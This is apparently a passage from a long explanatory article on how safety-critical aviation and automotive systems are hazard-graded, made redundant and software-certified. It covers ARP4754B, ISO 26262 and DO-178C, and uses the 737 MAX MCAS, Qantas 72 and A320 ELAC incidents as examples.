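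SAE's ARP4754B and ARP4761A, both issued in December 2023, set out how to do this. ARP4754B covers the development process, from defining the aircraft's functions and assigning their levels to checking that the finished systems meet their requirements. ARP4761A explains the safety analyses that go with it:

1. A functional hazard assessment of the whole aircraft, then of each system, identifies the failure conditions and their grades.
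2. A preliminary system safety assessment examines the proposed design and divides each target among its parts.
3. A system safety assessment checks whether the design as built meets the targets.

The FAA recognises these methods as a means of compliance.

A failure of automatic landing can be catastrophic, so the function as a whole is level A, but some of its parts can be developed to a lower level. If a catastrophe requires two independent parts to go wrong together, ARP4754B allows both to be developed to level B, or one to level A and the other to level C, provided the manufacturer shows that the same mistake could not enter both. A camera and neural network whose wrong output could cause a catastrophe on its own would still have to be developed to level A.

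### How a lane-keeping fault gets its grade

Carmakers use an international standard, ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by malfunctions and leaves hazards that arise when nothing has broken to a separate standard. Engineers rate each hazard on three scales:

- **Severity** runs up to S3, which covers life-threatening injuries with uncertain survival and fatal injuries.
- **Exposure** measures how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter. E4 means more than 10 percent of operating time, and E3 means 1 to 10 percent.
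- **Controllability** measures how many drivers or other road users could avoid the harm. C1 means at least 99 percent, C2 at least 90 percent, and C3 fewer than 90 percent.

The standard gives the result in a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, the carmaker's ordinary quality management is enough.

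Suppose lane keeping suddenly steers a car towards oncoming traffic at 90 km/h. A head-on crash at that speed has a severity rating of S3. If the car spends more than a tenth of its time on two-way roads with traffic, exposure is E4. The controllability rating depends on how strongly the system can turn the wheel and whether the driver is holding it.

| Assumption | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Grade |
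|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong steering force, driver's hands off the wheel | S3 | E4 | C3 | ASIL D |
| Weaker force, driver's hands on the wheel | S3 | E4 | C2 | ASIL C |
| Force so weak that almost any driver can resist it | S3 | E4 | C1 | ASIL B |
| Strong force, but oncoming traffic for only 5 percent of driving time | S3 | E3 | C3 | ASIL C |

Changing one judgement moves the grade by one step, which changes how much development and testing the carmaker must do. For random hardware faults, ISO 26262 suggests a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour at ASIL D and 10⁻⁷ at ASIL C.

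Evidence for the controllability rating can be weak. Suppose all 20 drivers in a test keep the car in its lane when the fault occurs. If only 90 percent of all drivers could do so, a test of 20 would still produce this result about 12 percent of the time. The test drivers may also be more alert than people driving home from work.

The landing example has no equivalent of the exposure scale. A carmaker can get a lower grade because a dangerous situation is uncommon, but an aircraft manufacturer has to assume that the aircraft is landing in fog.

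### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the 2010s Boeing fitted its 737 with larger engines. The old mounting left too little ground clearance, so Boeing moved the engines forward and up. This made the nose tend to rise further at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In one test manoeuvre the pilot felt the control column's resistance slacken where the regulations call for a smooth change. Small metal vanes on the wings did not fix the problem, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing then added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

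MCAS activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, describes the sequence. When the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold, MCAS turned the horizontal stabilizer, the large surface at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel. If the measured angle remained high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

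Boeing first intended MCAS for fairly high speeds, where a small movement of the tail's stabilizer has a large effect. In March 2016 it extended MCAS to low speeds, which required larger movements. One activation could then move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, instead of about 0.6. Boeing had pilots reassess the hazard in a simulator and kept the same hazard grade.

Boeing graded the hazard as major, assuming that pilots would readily notice the stabilizer moving, counteract it immediately with the column and the trim switches, and follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer if it continued. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions. A major failure condition is allowed to occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, and the ban on single failures does not apply to it. Boeing could therefore rely on one sensor, which the rule would have prohibited if Boeing had graded the hazard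 as catastrophic.

The simulator tests that supported the grade moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, but did not simulate what would trigger MCAS. A false angle-of-attack reading that triggers MCAS also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and brings up alerts that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differ. The NTSB found that neither the tests nor the written safety assessment accounted for how these warnings together would affect the pilots.

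In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic because the aircraft could not be kept from overspeeding. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing never shared this result with the FAA, airlines or their pilots.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The pilots countered each activation, though only partly for the last few. All 189 people on board died. A different crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several activations, they turned off the electric trim, which let them land safely.

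After the crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual that told pilots how to recognise the fault and to turn off the electric trim. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had the same kind of sensor failure just after takeoff. Flight data indicate that the pilots did turn off the trim, but by then the aircraft was so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling hard on the column. The electric trim appears to have been on again about half a minute before impact. MCAS activated once more, and all 157 people on board died. The two crashes killed 346 people.

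### How the grade passed review

The FAA delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, selected Boeing employees examine Boeing's designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays these employees, but they are supposed to represent the FAA's interests.

At a 2013 meeting about how to describe MCAS, Boeing employees warned that emphasising it as a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact", according to the minutes. They proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system, and a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed. Boeing later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had not hidden MCAS, and that it had repeatedly told regulators about it by name and described it as new. The committee accepted that Boeing had disclosed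 that MCAS existed but concluded that Boeing's description obscured its importance.

On 30 March 2016, hours after its programme leaders approved the more powerful MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed. The Columbian's report on an inspector general's review said the official who approved the removal did not know that MCAS had become more powerful. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) said that FAA flight-test staff knew, but the engineers responsible for certification did not. Those engineers examined MCAS in detail only after the first crash.

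An international panel of aviation authorities concluded, in a passage quoted in AVweb's *Review Panel*, that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess Boeing's work independently. The panel did not regard delegation as unsafe in itself. The Department of Transportation's inspector general (OIG, 2021) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. That process had allowed the grade, and the inspector general also found that it did not make the employees acting for the FAA independent enough.

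### Changes in law and rules

The FAA let a modified 737 MAX return to service in November 2020. MCAS now compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and cannot move the stabilizer further than pilots can counteract by pulling back on the column. The FAA (2022) treated the original reliance on a single sensor, the repeated commands, the extent of the stabilizer movement and the assumed pilot response as separate safety issues. Senate Commerce Committee staff reported that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the new FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times to an MCAS failure.

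In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about their designs and gives the FAA a say in which of their employees may act on the agency's behalf. In 2022 Congress exempted the remaining 737 MAX versions from a new requirement for a modern crew-alerting system, on condition that MAX aircraft get an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall warnings.

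Two FAA rules followed in 2024. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) required aircraft manufacturers to search for and manage safety risks systematically, a duty airlines already had. The rewritten section 25.1309, which took effect in September, had been in preparation since before the MAX crashes and mostly concerns hidden failures and consistency between systems. It addresses accident investigators' recommendations from 1999, 2002 and 2014, but not the seven that the NTSB made after the crashes.

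The new circular on section 25.1309 addresses those crashes more directly. A manufacturer that relies on a pilot's response should now verify that the warning will appear and that pilots will recognise it and can be expected to act in time. It should also consider what happens if they don't. But the FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of pilot error. If reviewers judge the warning recognisable and the workload acceptable, the analysis may still treat the pilot's action as certain to succeed, even if that judgement is mistaken.

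The FAA still delegates some certification work to manufacturers. In September 2025 it again let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some individual 737 MAX aircraft, a power it had withdrawn in 2019. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General lists two of its 14 recommendations as open. One is for the FAA to update its rule on changed products, which lets a manufacturer certify a new version of an old design partly to older standards.

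### Grading a learned component

Engineers can use the same hazard assessment for the camera-based landing function. The FAA notes that aircraft-level failure conditions do not depend on how a function is implemented. A network that places the runway 30 metres too far left has the same effect as a radio receiver that does so. The error is still catastrophic near the ground in fog, and its limit is still 10⁻⁹ per landing. The definition of a failure condition includes the effects of development errors, so it covers this error even if the camera, computer and network are all working as built.

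The engineers do have to reconsider which failures the pilots would notice. An ILS transmitter has a monitor that shuts it down when its beam drifts, and the aircraft's receiver then warns of the missing signal. A network can output a wrong position without any broken part to trigger a warning. Some failure conditions that counted as detected in the radio version may therefore be undetected in the camera version and receive a more severe grade. The camera version also adds failure conditions, such as mistaking a taxiway for the runway. If the manufacturer wants approval to land into a low sun, it cannot discount a failure on the grounds that low sun is rare.

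A company that cannot produce level A evidence for its network has a strong incentive to seek a lower grade. It might restrict the function to clear weather and argue that pilots will see the runway, notice a wrong approach and take over. This argument can be sound, but it depends on a judgement about how pilots will respond, as Boeing's grade for MCAS did.

Suppose the network's error makes the aircraft drift sideways at 2 metres per second, starting above the runway centreline at a height of 200 feet. After about 11 seconds, the aircraft's centre passes the edge of a 45-metre-wide runway, roughly 60 feet above the ground. The pilots have to notice the drift, decide that the automation is wrong and correct the path before then. A simulator test of the assumption that they will do so should reproduce the gradual drift and the absence of a warning, and use pilots who do not know that the drift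 is coming.

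## Arrange redundant sensors and computers to meet the target

No single sensor or computer can meet a limit of one undetected guidance error in a billion landings. If a landing channel (a radio receiver and the computer that uses its signal) gave false guidance without a warning once in 100,000 landings, that would be ten thousand times too often. The rule against catastrophic single failures would also prohibit relying on one channel. Manufacturers therefore install several channels and compare their outputs.

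### Pairs and votes

The simplest arrangement is a command-and-monitor pair. The command channel calculates where a control surface should go and moves it. The monitor channel makes the same calculation from its own inputs and compares the results. If they differ by more than a set amount for longer than a set time, the monitor disconnects the command channel.

Two healthy receivers never agree exactly, so a tight threshold for disagreement disconnects working equipment, while a loose one lets a real error act for longer. If one channel's guidance drifts sideways at 2 metres per second, a threshold of 5 metres and a delay of one second allow an error of 7 metres before the pair disconnects.

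Comparing two channels can reveal a fault but not which channel has it, so the system has to stop. A fail-passive landing system disconnects with a warning and leaves the aircraft in trim and near its path, and the pilots then land by hand or climb away. A fail-operational system can complete the landing after a failure. It needs either a second pair of channels that takes over or at least three channels that can outvote a faulty one. Voting systems often use the middle value instead of the average. If three radio altimeters read 50, 51 and 200 feet, the average is about 100 feet but the middle value is 51.

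Comparing two channels makes false guidance rarer but interruptions more common. In the example, a pair disconnects when either channel goes wrong, which happens on about 2 in 100,000 landings (2 × 10⁻⁵). If all those disconnections came at 100 feet in fog, they would exceed the limit of 10⁻⁵ for losing guidance with a warning. Two independent pairs would both disconnect on (2 × 10⁻⁵)² = 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ of landings.

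### The A320's computers

The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, has two elevator aileron computers (ELACs) and three spoiler elevator computers (SECs). Each computer contains a command channel and a monitor channel. ELAC 2 normally moves the elevators, the surfaces that pitch the nose up or down. If ELAC 2 fails, ELAC 1 takes over, and if both fail, the SECs can take over.

Airbus also wanted protection against design mistakes, which identical computers would share. The ELACs and SECs came from different manufacturers and used different processors. The command and monitor channels of each type ran different programs, so the five computers ran four programs in total. If all five computers stop, the pilots still have mechanical links to the rudder and the horizontal stabilizer.

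The autopilots are separate computers that send their commands through this system. With both autopilots working, the A320's display shows "CAT 3 DUAL", which means an automatic landing is fail-operational. With only one, it shows "CAT 3 SINGLE", and the landing is fail-passive.

### A fault tree for the landing

Engineers build a fault tree by starting with the outcome to avoid, here undetected false guidance near the ground in fog, and working back to its causes. They use an AND gate where several causes must all occur, and multiply the probabilities if the causes are independent. They use an OR gate where any one cause is enough, and add the probabilities if the causes are rare.

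Assume the landing system compares two channels, each of which gives false guidance once in 100,000 landings, and that 1 percent of the faults affect both.

| Route to undetected false guidance | Calculation | Probability per landing |
|---|---|---|
| Separate faults in both channels | 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| One fault that affects both channels | 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Either route | Sum | About 10⁻⁷ |

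If all faults were independent, the design would be ten times better than the target of 10⁻⁹, but the 1 percent that are shared make it a hundred times worse than the target. The first row overstates the risk from independent faults, because two unrelated errors would seldom match closely enough to pass the comparison. A shared fault can shift both channels by the same amount, which the comparison cannot detect.

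A third identical channel would not lower the 10⁻⁷ failure probability if the shared fault affected that channel too. To meet the target with two channels, the manufacturer would have to reduce shared faults to about one in 11,000. Nobody can measure so small a fraction directly, because that would take records of tens of thousands of faults.

### How engineers look for common causes

Engineers therefore search the design for ways in which one cause could defeat several channels. The procedure in ARP4761A has three parts:

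- **Zonal safety analysis** examines each area of the aircraft for parts that could damage their neighbours, such as a water pipe above two computers.
- **Particular risks analysis** follows one event, such as a fire, a lightning strike or a burst engine, through everything it could damage.
- **Common mode analysis** checks the independence that each AND gate assumes. Two channels might share a power supply, a software requirement, a faulty batch of chips or a technician who makes the same mistake on both.

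A 1989 crash showed why the layout of redundant systems matters. The fan disc in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst, and the damage drained all three hydraulic systems. The pilots steered by adjusting the thrust of the two remaining engines, but more than 100 people died in the crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa.

In the landing example, both receivers use the same localizer beam. If the beam bends, both indicate the same wrong centreline, so comparing them cannot reveal the error. The ground station therefore needs its own monitor. A fault tree that covered only the onboard equipment would omit this cause of failure.

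### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Using different programs, as Airbus did, reduces the risk of shared mistakes, but how much depends on whether programmers who work separately make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this with students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 1986).

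Twenty-seven students each wrote a program from the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

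Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. Eight programs failed together on each of two cases.

Four programmers made the same subtle error of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Others forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. The failures that the researchers analysed first each involved programs from both universities, so being taught at the same university did not explain them.

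Voting still helped. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one program and 0.00004 for three programs with a majority vote, which is about 18 times lower. The individual failure rates imply that three programs that failed independently would have reached about 0.000001, more than 600 times lower than one program.

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had helped develop the method, and his former students. They argued that the programs came from a casual classroom exercise with too little testing, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, the 82 faults found before acceptance included only one identical pair.

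Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults does not measure how often programs fail together, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. They also pointed out that the rival experiment's 64-page specification had prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. A NASA-led experiment, whose team included one of their critics, tested 20 programs from four universities and also found that the programs did not fail independently.

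The experiment does not provide a correlation figure for aircraft software, because its programs were short, addressed a single problem, and were written mostly by inexperienced programmers. But it rules out multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs without other evidence that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot supply that evidence at the level of reliability aircraft need.

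Language models have made it easy to produce extra versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with many programs for one specification. If the same model writes all of them, the mistakes it tends to make are an obvious common cause of failure.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet. Its three air data inertial reference units supplied the flight-control computers with measurements such as altitude, speed and angle of attack. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's accident investigators, the ATSB, found that one unit began to send brief false values, or spikes. Two minutes later, the computers reacted to false angles of attack by pushing the nose down.

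The movement threw people who were not wearing seat belts into the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were hurt. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. The crew declared an emergency and landed at Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia.

Two of the three units were working correctly, and the computers were designed to reject spikes from the third. The computers normally used the average of two angle-of-attack readings and checked them against the middle value of all three. When one of the two readings jumped away from the middle value, the computers held the last good average for 1.2 seconds. Most spikes ended within that time. If another spike was present when the 1.2 seconds expired, the computers used the false value in their calculation. They then responded as if the aircraft were close to a stall.

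The A330 has three primary flight-control computers, but they all used this algorithm, so their agreement provided no protection. Airbus redesigned the algorithm so that incorrect data from one unit could no longer affect the result. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* reports that investigators never found what triggered the spikes. They considered radio transmissions from a nearby naval station an unlikely cause.

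This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. One event is weak evidence for a rate, but it suggests about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is below the limit for a hazardous failure but far above the limit for a catastrophic one. Ordinary flight testing would probably not have found a failure this rare.

### JetBlue flight 1230

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet in smooth, clear air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the path after four or five seconds. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa.

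JetBlue identified ELAC 2 as the cause and replaced it, according to its fault report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. BEA, the French investigation agency, adds in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* that the pitch-down probably happened while control was switching between ELACs. If so, the backup took over, but too late to prevent the injuries.

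Four weeks later, Airbus warned airlines in *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) that solar flares could expose a weakness in the ELAC B computer when it runs software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators might move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier software on the same computer did not have the weakness.

EASA issued an emergency directive the same day, 28 November. Airlines had to return affected aircraft to the older L103+ software, or install computers that had it, before the next passenger flight after the directive took effect. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft were affected. Airbus estimated three hours of labour for each. Both ELACs ran L104, so neither could protect against a flaw in the other's software, and airlines had to change both. FlightGlobal's *A320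 grounding linked to software update* reported that Airbus had introduced L104 as a safety improvement.

Airbus's explanation involves a known hazard, in which a high-energy particle strikes a memory chip and turns a 0 into a 1, or the reverse. The avionics engineer Dewi Daniels said the A380's landing-gear software guards against this by keeping three copies of critical data, one with every bit inverted, so it can detect a corrupted copy and restore it from the others. Daniels (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, guessed that L104 had added a function without protecting its data in this way.

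The evidence for a solar flare is weaker than the evidence for a computer fault. Ryden and Dyer (2025), in *Expert comment*, found it puzzling that Airbus blamed "intense" solar radiation, because levels on 30 October were normal. Their model indicates that radiation at cruising height briefly reached almost ten times normal on 11 November, while many aircraft still had L104. The European Space Agency later said in *When the Sun disrupts aviation* that it knew of no major impact on aviation from that event. Cosmic rays could still have flipped a bit on 30 October, because they come from outside the solar system and reach aircraft even when the Sun is quiet.

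The investigation is still open, and investigators have not confirmed a cause. The latest NTSB account, reproduced by the independent site NTSB Reports (2025), lists a concern about ELAC software design as a "possible contributing factor", based on Airbus's preliminary assessment. It does not mention radiation. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July, uses similarly cautious wording. It keeps the ban on L104 but lets airlines install other approved ELAC versions as well as L103+.

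### Air India flight 2379

The A320's computers need hydraulic power to move the control surfaces, and three separate systems supply it. On 4 August 2026, all three failed within two seconds on an Air India A320neo flying from Phuket to Delhi and recovered within seven seconds, according to The New Indian Express' *AI's Phuket-Delhi flight lost controls for four seconds after multiple hydraulic failures* (2026).

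According to Airbus's initial analysis of the flight data, reported in *Airbus flags hydraulics failure in AI2379 plunge* (Raj, 2026), the elevators and ailerons were unavailable for about four seconds, and the autopilot disconnected. After stall warnings, the co-pilot pushed the stick forward, but the aircraft did not respond until hydraulic power returned. It dropped about 300 feet, and 24 people were injured.

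The cause is unknown. A preliminary report by India's accident investigators explained neither the near-simultaneous failures nor the rapid recovery, according to Hindustan Times' *Hydraulics fail in seconds, no route diversion* (2026). Airbus asked Air India to check the pressure sensors, switches and wiring as well as the hydraulic systems. A common cause is much more likely than three unrelated faults within two seconds.

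### Redundant neural networks

If a frozen network misreads an image, a second copy of it will misread that image in the same way. In the camera-based landing function, copies would therefore protect against a broken computer but not against a misleading view of the runway. A manufacturer could train two different networks, as Airbus used different programs, but research on image recognition gives little reason to expect their errors to be independent.

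In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues split a set of handwritten digits in half and trained networks on each half. They then slightly altered images so that one network misread them. Networks trained on the other half also misread many of the altered images.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, studied errors with a measure called error consistency:

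κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Two systems agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90 percent of the time, they would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of images. κ measures agreement beyond chance. It is 0 when the systems' errors are independent and 1 when they make errors on exactly the same images. Convolutional networks, then the standard type for images, were remarkably consistent with one another even when their architectures differed, but their consistency with people was little above chance.

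Errors do become less correlated as training methods and data diverge, as Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) found in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*. But all three papers studied classification, not runway positions, and the landing function requires far more independence than such experiments can establish. If each of two networks is badly wrong once in 10,000 landings and they share a tenth of those errors, both are wrong once in 100,000 landings, which is ten thousand times the limit.

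Sensors that work on different physical principles are more likely to fail independently. The aircraft can use satellite navigation, inertial sensors and a database of runway coordinates to calculate where the runway should appear, then compare the result with the network's estimate. Low sun can interfere with the camera and jamming can interfere with satellite signals, but neither affects both. If the network mistakes a parallel taxiway 150 metres away for the runway, the two estimates will differ by about 150 metres.

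The two sources can still share errors. If the manufacturer used the same runway database to label the training images, a wrong coordinate could shift both positions. The software that compares them can also be at fault, as on Qantas flight 72. If a network is badly wrong once in 10,000 landings, the system meets the target only if the check misses no more than one in 100,000 of those errors.

Two sources that disagree also leave the system fail-passive, since there is no third source to break the tie. An ordinary camera may detect nothing in fog, which leaves nothing to compare the other source with. Landing in fog would need another source that works in those conditions, such as radar, or a simpler trusted backup.

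Carmakers often combine cameras with radar in emergency braking for the same reason, but a disagreement between sensors is harder to resolve on the road. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it brakes for more false alarms and can be hit from behind. If it waits for both to agree, it misses obstacles that only one detects. A car also cannot climb away and try again as an aircraft can, so if nobody is ready to take over the steering, the system has to keep working long enough to stop the car safely.

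## Write and verify the software to the assigned level

A program that compares two height readings can itself contain mistakes, and most manufacturers look for them by following DO-178C, the RTCA standard for airborne software. The standard lists objectives, such as showing that the code complies with its requirements, and manufacturers choose how to meet them. According to the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a company that adopts the standard should satisfy every objective for the software's level.

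*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) lists how many objectives apply at each level and how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code.

| Level | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check | Code coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | Modified condition/decision coverage |
| B | 69 | 18 | Decision coverage |
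| C | 62 | 5 | Statement coverage |
| D | 26 | 2 | None |

Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but it requires independence, meaning a check by someone other than the author, for twelve more objectives. The number of objectives increases most between levels D and C, because level D requires no evidence about the software's detailed design or source code.

### From a requirement to a tested program

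The developers first write plans for certification, development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance. The authority can then audit the project in stages. FAA guidance describes reviews of planning, development and verification, and a final review before approval.

Suppose the automatic landing function has to disconnect when its two radio altimeters disagree. The developers refine this requirement until a programmer can implement it without guessing.

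| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement | Below 200 feet, disconnect the autopilot with a warning if the two height readings disagree |
| High-level software requirement | Command the disconnection if the readings differ by more than 10 feet for half a second |
| Low-level requirement | Every 50 milliseconds, add 1 to a counter if the difference exceeds 10 feet, and otherwise reset it to 0. Report a disagreement when the counter is 10 or more |
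| Code | `if abs(h1 - h2) > 10 then count := count + 1; else count := 0; end if;` `disagree := (count >= 10);` |
| Tests | A steady difference of 9 feet: no disconnection. A difference of 11 feet for nine cycles: no disconnection. The same difference for ten cycles: disconnection |

Reviewers check each stage against the one before. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) lists seven objectives for high-level requirements. Among other things, the requirements must be accurate and consistent, suit the computer that will run the program, and be specific enough to verify.

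The developers also record links between the stages. An auditor should be able to trace a system requirement forwards to its code and tests, and trace any line of code back to the requirement that explains why it exists. Zietsman (2026) notes in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that code with no requirement behind it counts as a certification finding even if it works correctly.

Tests must include abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. If the programmer stores the counter in eight bits, its maximum value is 255. After 12.8 seconds of continuous disagreement, the counter wraps round to 0, and for the next half second the program reports that the altimeters agree. All three tests in the table would still pass, but a test with a longer disagreement would expose the fault. The developers would then add a low-level requirement to stop the counter at 10.

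Each such correction creates a new version of the program, and an old test result may not apply to it. Configuration control is the record-keeping that prevents confusion between versions. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA reconstruction of the reasoning behind DO-178C, explains why its parts are needed: without problem reports, people could find a fault and then forget it, and nobody could be sure of reproducing the program that the aircraft carries unless the compiler version was controlled.

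### Four tests for "A and (B or C)"

An altimeter can also report its own failure. The complete rule for disconnecting is then

disconnect = A and (B or C)

where A means that the aircraft is landing automatically below 200 feet, B that the two readings disagree, and C that an altimeter reports a fault.

Statement coverage requires the tests to execute every statement in the code. Decision coverage requires each logical expression as a whole to come out both true and false. Two tests can sometimes achieve this without ever making one of the expression's conditions true. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

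| Test | A | B | C | Disconnect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have different outcomes, so A affects the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C.

Trying every combination would take eight tests here, and the number doubles with each added condition. MC/DC generally needs only one test more than the number of conditions. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives figures for five pieces of level A equipment. About four-fifths of their 20,256 logical expressions had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. At 100 tests per second, trying every combination of 36 conditions would take about 22 years, whereas MC/DC could need as few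 as 37 tests.

Using only four tests can miss an error. Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "(A and B) or C". All four tests still give the expected results and achieve full MC/DC of the wrong expression, yet the autopilot would disconnect in cruise whenever an altimeter reported a fault. If the tester replaces test 2 with one in which only C is true, the set still achieves MC/DC and also exposes the error. A project's choice between the two sets depends on how carefully someone reads the requirement.

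For this reason, DO-178C uses coverage to measure the tests, not to write them. Engineers derive the tests from the requirements, run them, and look for code that the tests never exercised. Such code may indicate a missing test, a missing requirement, or behavior nobody asked for. Hayhurst and colleagues warn that engineers who write tests from the code instead tend to treat whatever the code does as correct.

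Full coverage doesn't show that the requirement is right. If the safe limit for disagreement was 5 feet and somebody specified 10, the code can implement the wrong limit correctly and pass every test with full coverage. MCAS could have passed all these checks, because its hazard lay in what Boeing had specified.

### Tools and proofs

Developers use other programs to generate code, run tests and measure coverage. If one of these tools replaces or automates a required step and nobody checks its output, a companion standard, DO-330, requires the manufacturer to qualify it, which means producing evidence that it can be trusted. DO-330 defines five qualification levels. A code generator for level A software needs the strictest, because its mistakes would end up in the aircraft. A tool that only measures coverage needs the least strict, because at worst it fails to reveal a mistake.

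Manufacturers usually leave the compiler unqualified and test the compiled program instead. At level A they must also examine any compiled instructions that have no counterpart in the source code. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests that execute every source statement may execute only 75 percent of the compiled instructions, or fewer.

Another companion standard, DO-333, allows mathematical proof to replace some reviews and tests. A test of the disagreement counter tries one sequence of readings, while a proof can show that the corrected counter never exceeds 10 for any sequence. A proof tool would also find the misplaced brackets by comparing the two expressions for all eight combinations. In 2003, a French analysis program called Astrée proved that 132,000 lines of flight-control code for the Airbus A340 were free of run-time errors such as overflow and division by zero.

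The manufacturer still has to test the program on the actual computer, because a proof applies to a mathematical description of the program and its hardware. A proof can also show only whether the program meets its stated requirement, not whether a requirement of 10 feet should have been 5.

### Does the process produce the safety?

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) repeats the common claim that no recorded commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure in software developed and certified under DO-178. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a software failure.

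The 737 MAX crashes do not count if the term means code that departs from its requirements. The 1993 crash of a Lufthansa A320 at Warsaw, which killed two people, does not count either. The software followed its specification when it held back the spoilers and reverse thrust for about nine seconds after landing on a wet runway, because the sensors did not yet indicate that the aircraft was firmly on the ground. On Qantas flight 72 the algorithm itself was unsound, but the aircraft landed. An Airbus A400M crashed near Seville in 2015, killing four people, apparently because its engine-control software lacked calibration data. It was a military transport on a test flight, so it also falls outside the claim.

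These distinctions matter for judging DO-178C because the record suggests that the standard is good at making code match its requirements, while the fatal errors have been in the requirements. Holloway and Graydon found the same division in the standard's logic, which supports a conclusion about safety with evidence only about correctness. That inference is valid only if a separate safety process has supplied requirements that cover everything safety needs. If those requirements are bad, developers may still implement them correctly.

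Even for correctness, nobody has established how much each objective contributes. Holloway and Graydon looked for the reasons behind the objectives, but for many they found none in the standard or its supporting documents. They report that members of the committee that revised DO-178 broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary. The members did not broadly agree on why, and they agreed even less on why each objective belonged to a particular level.

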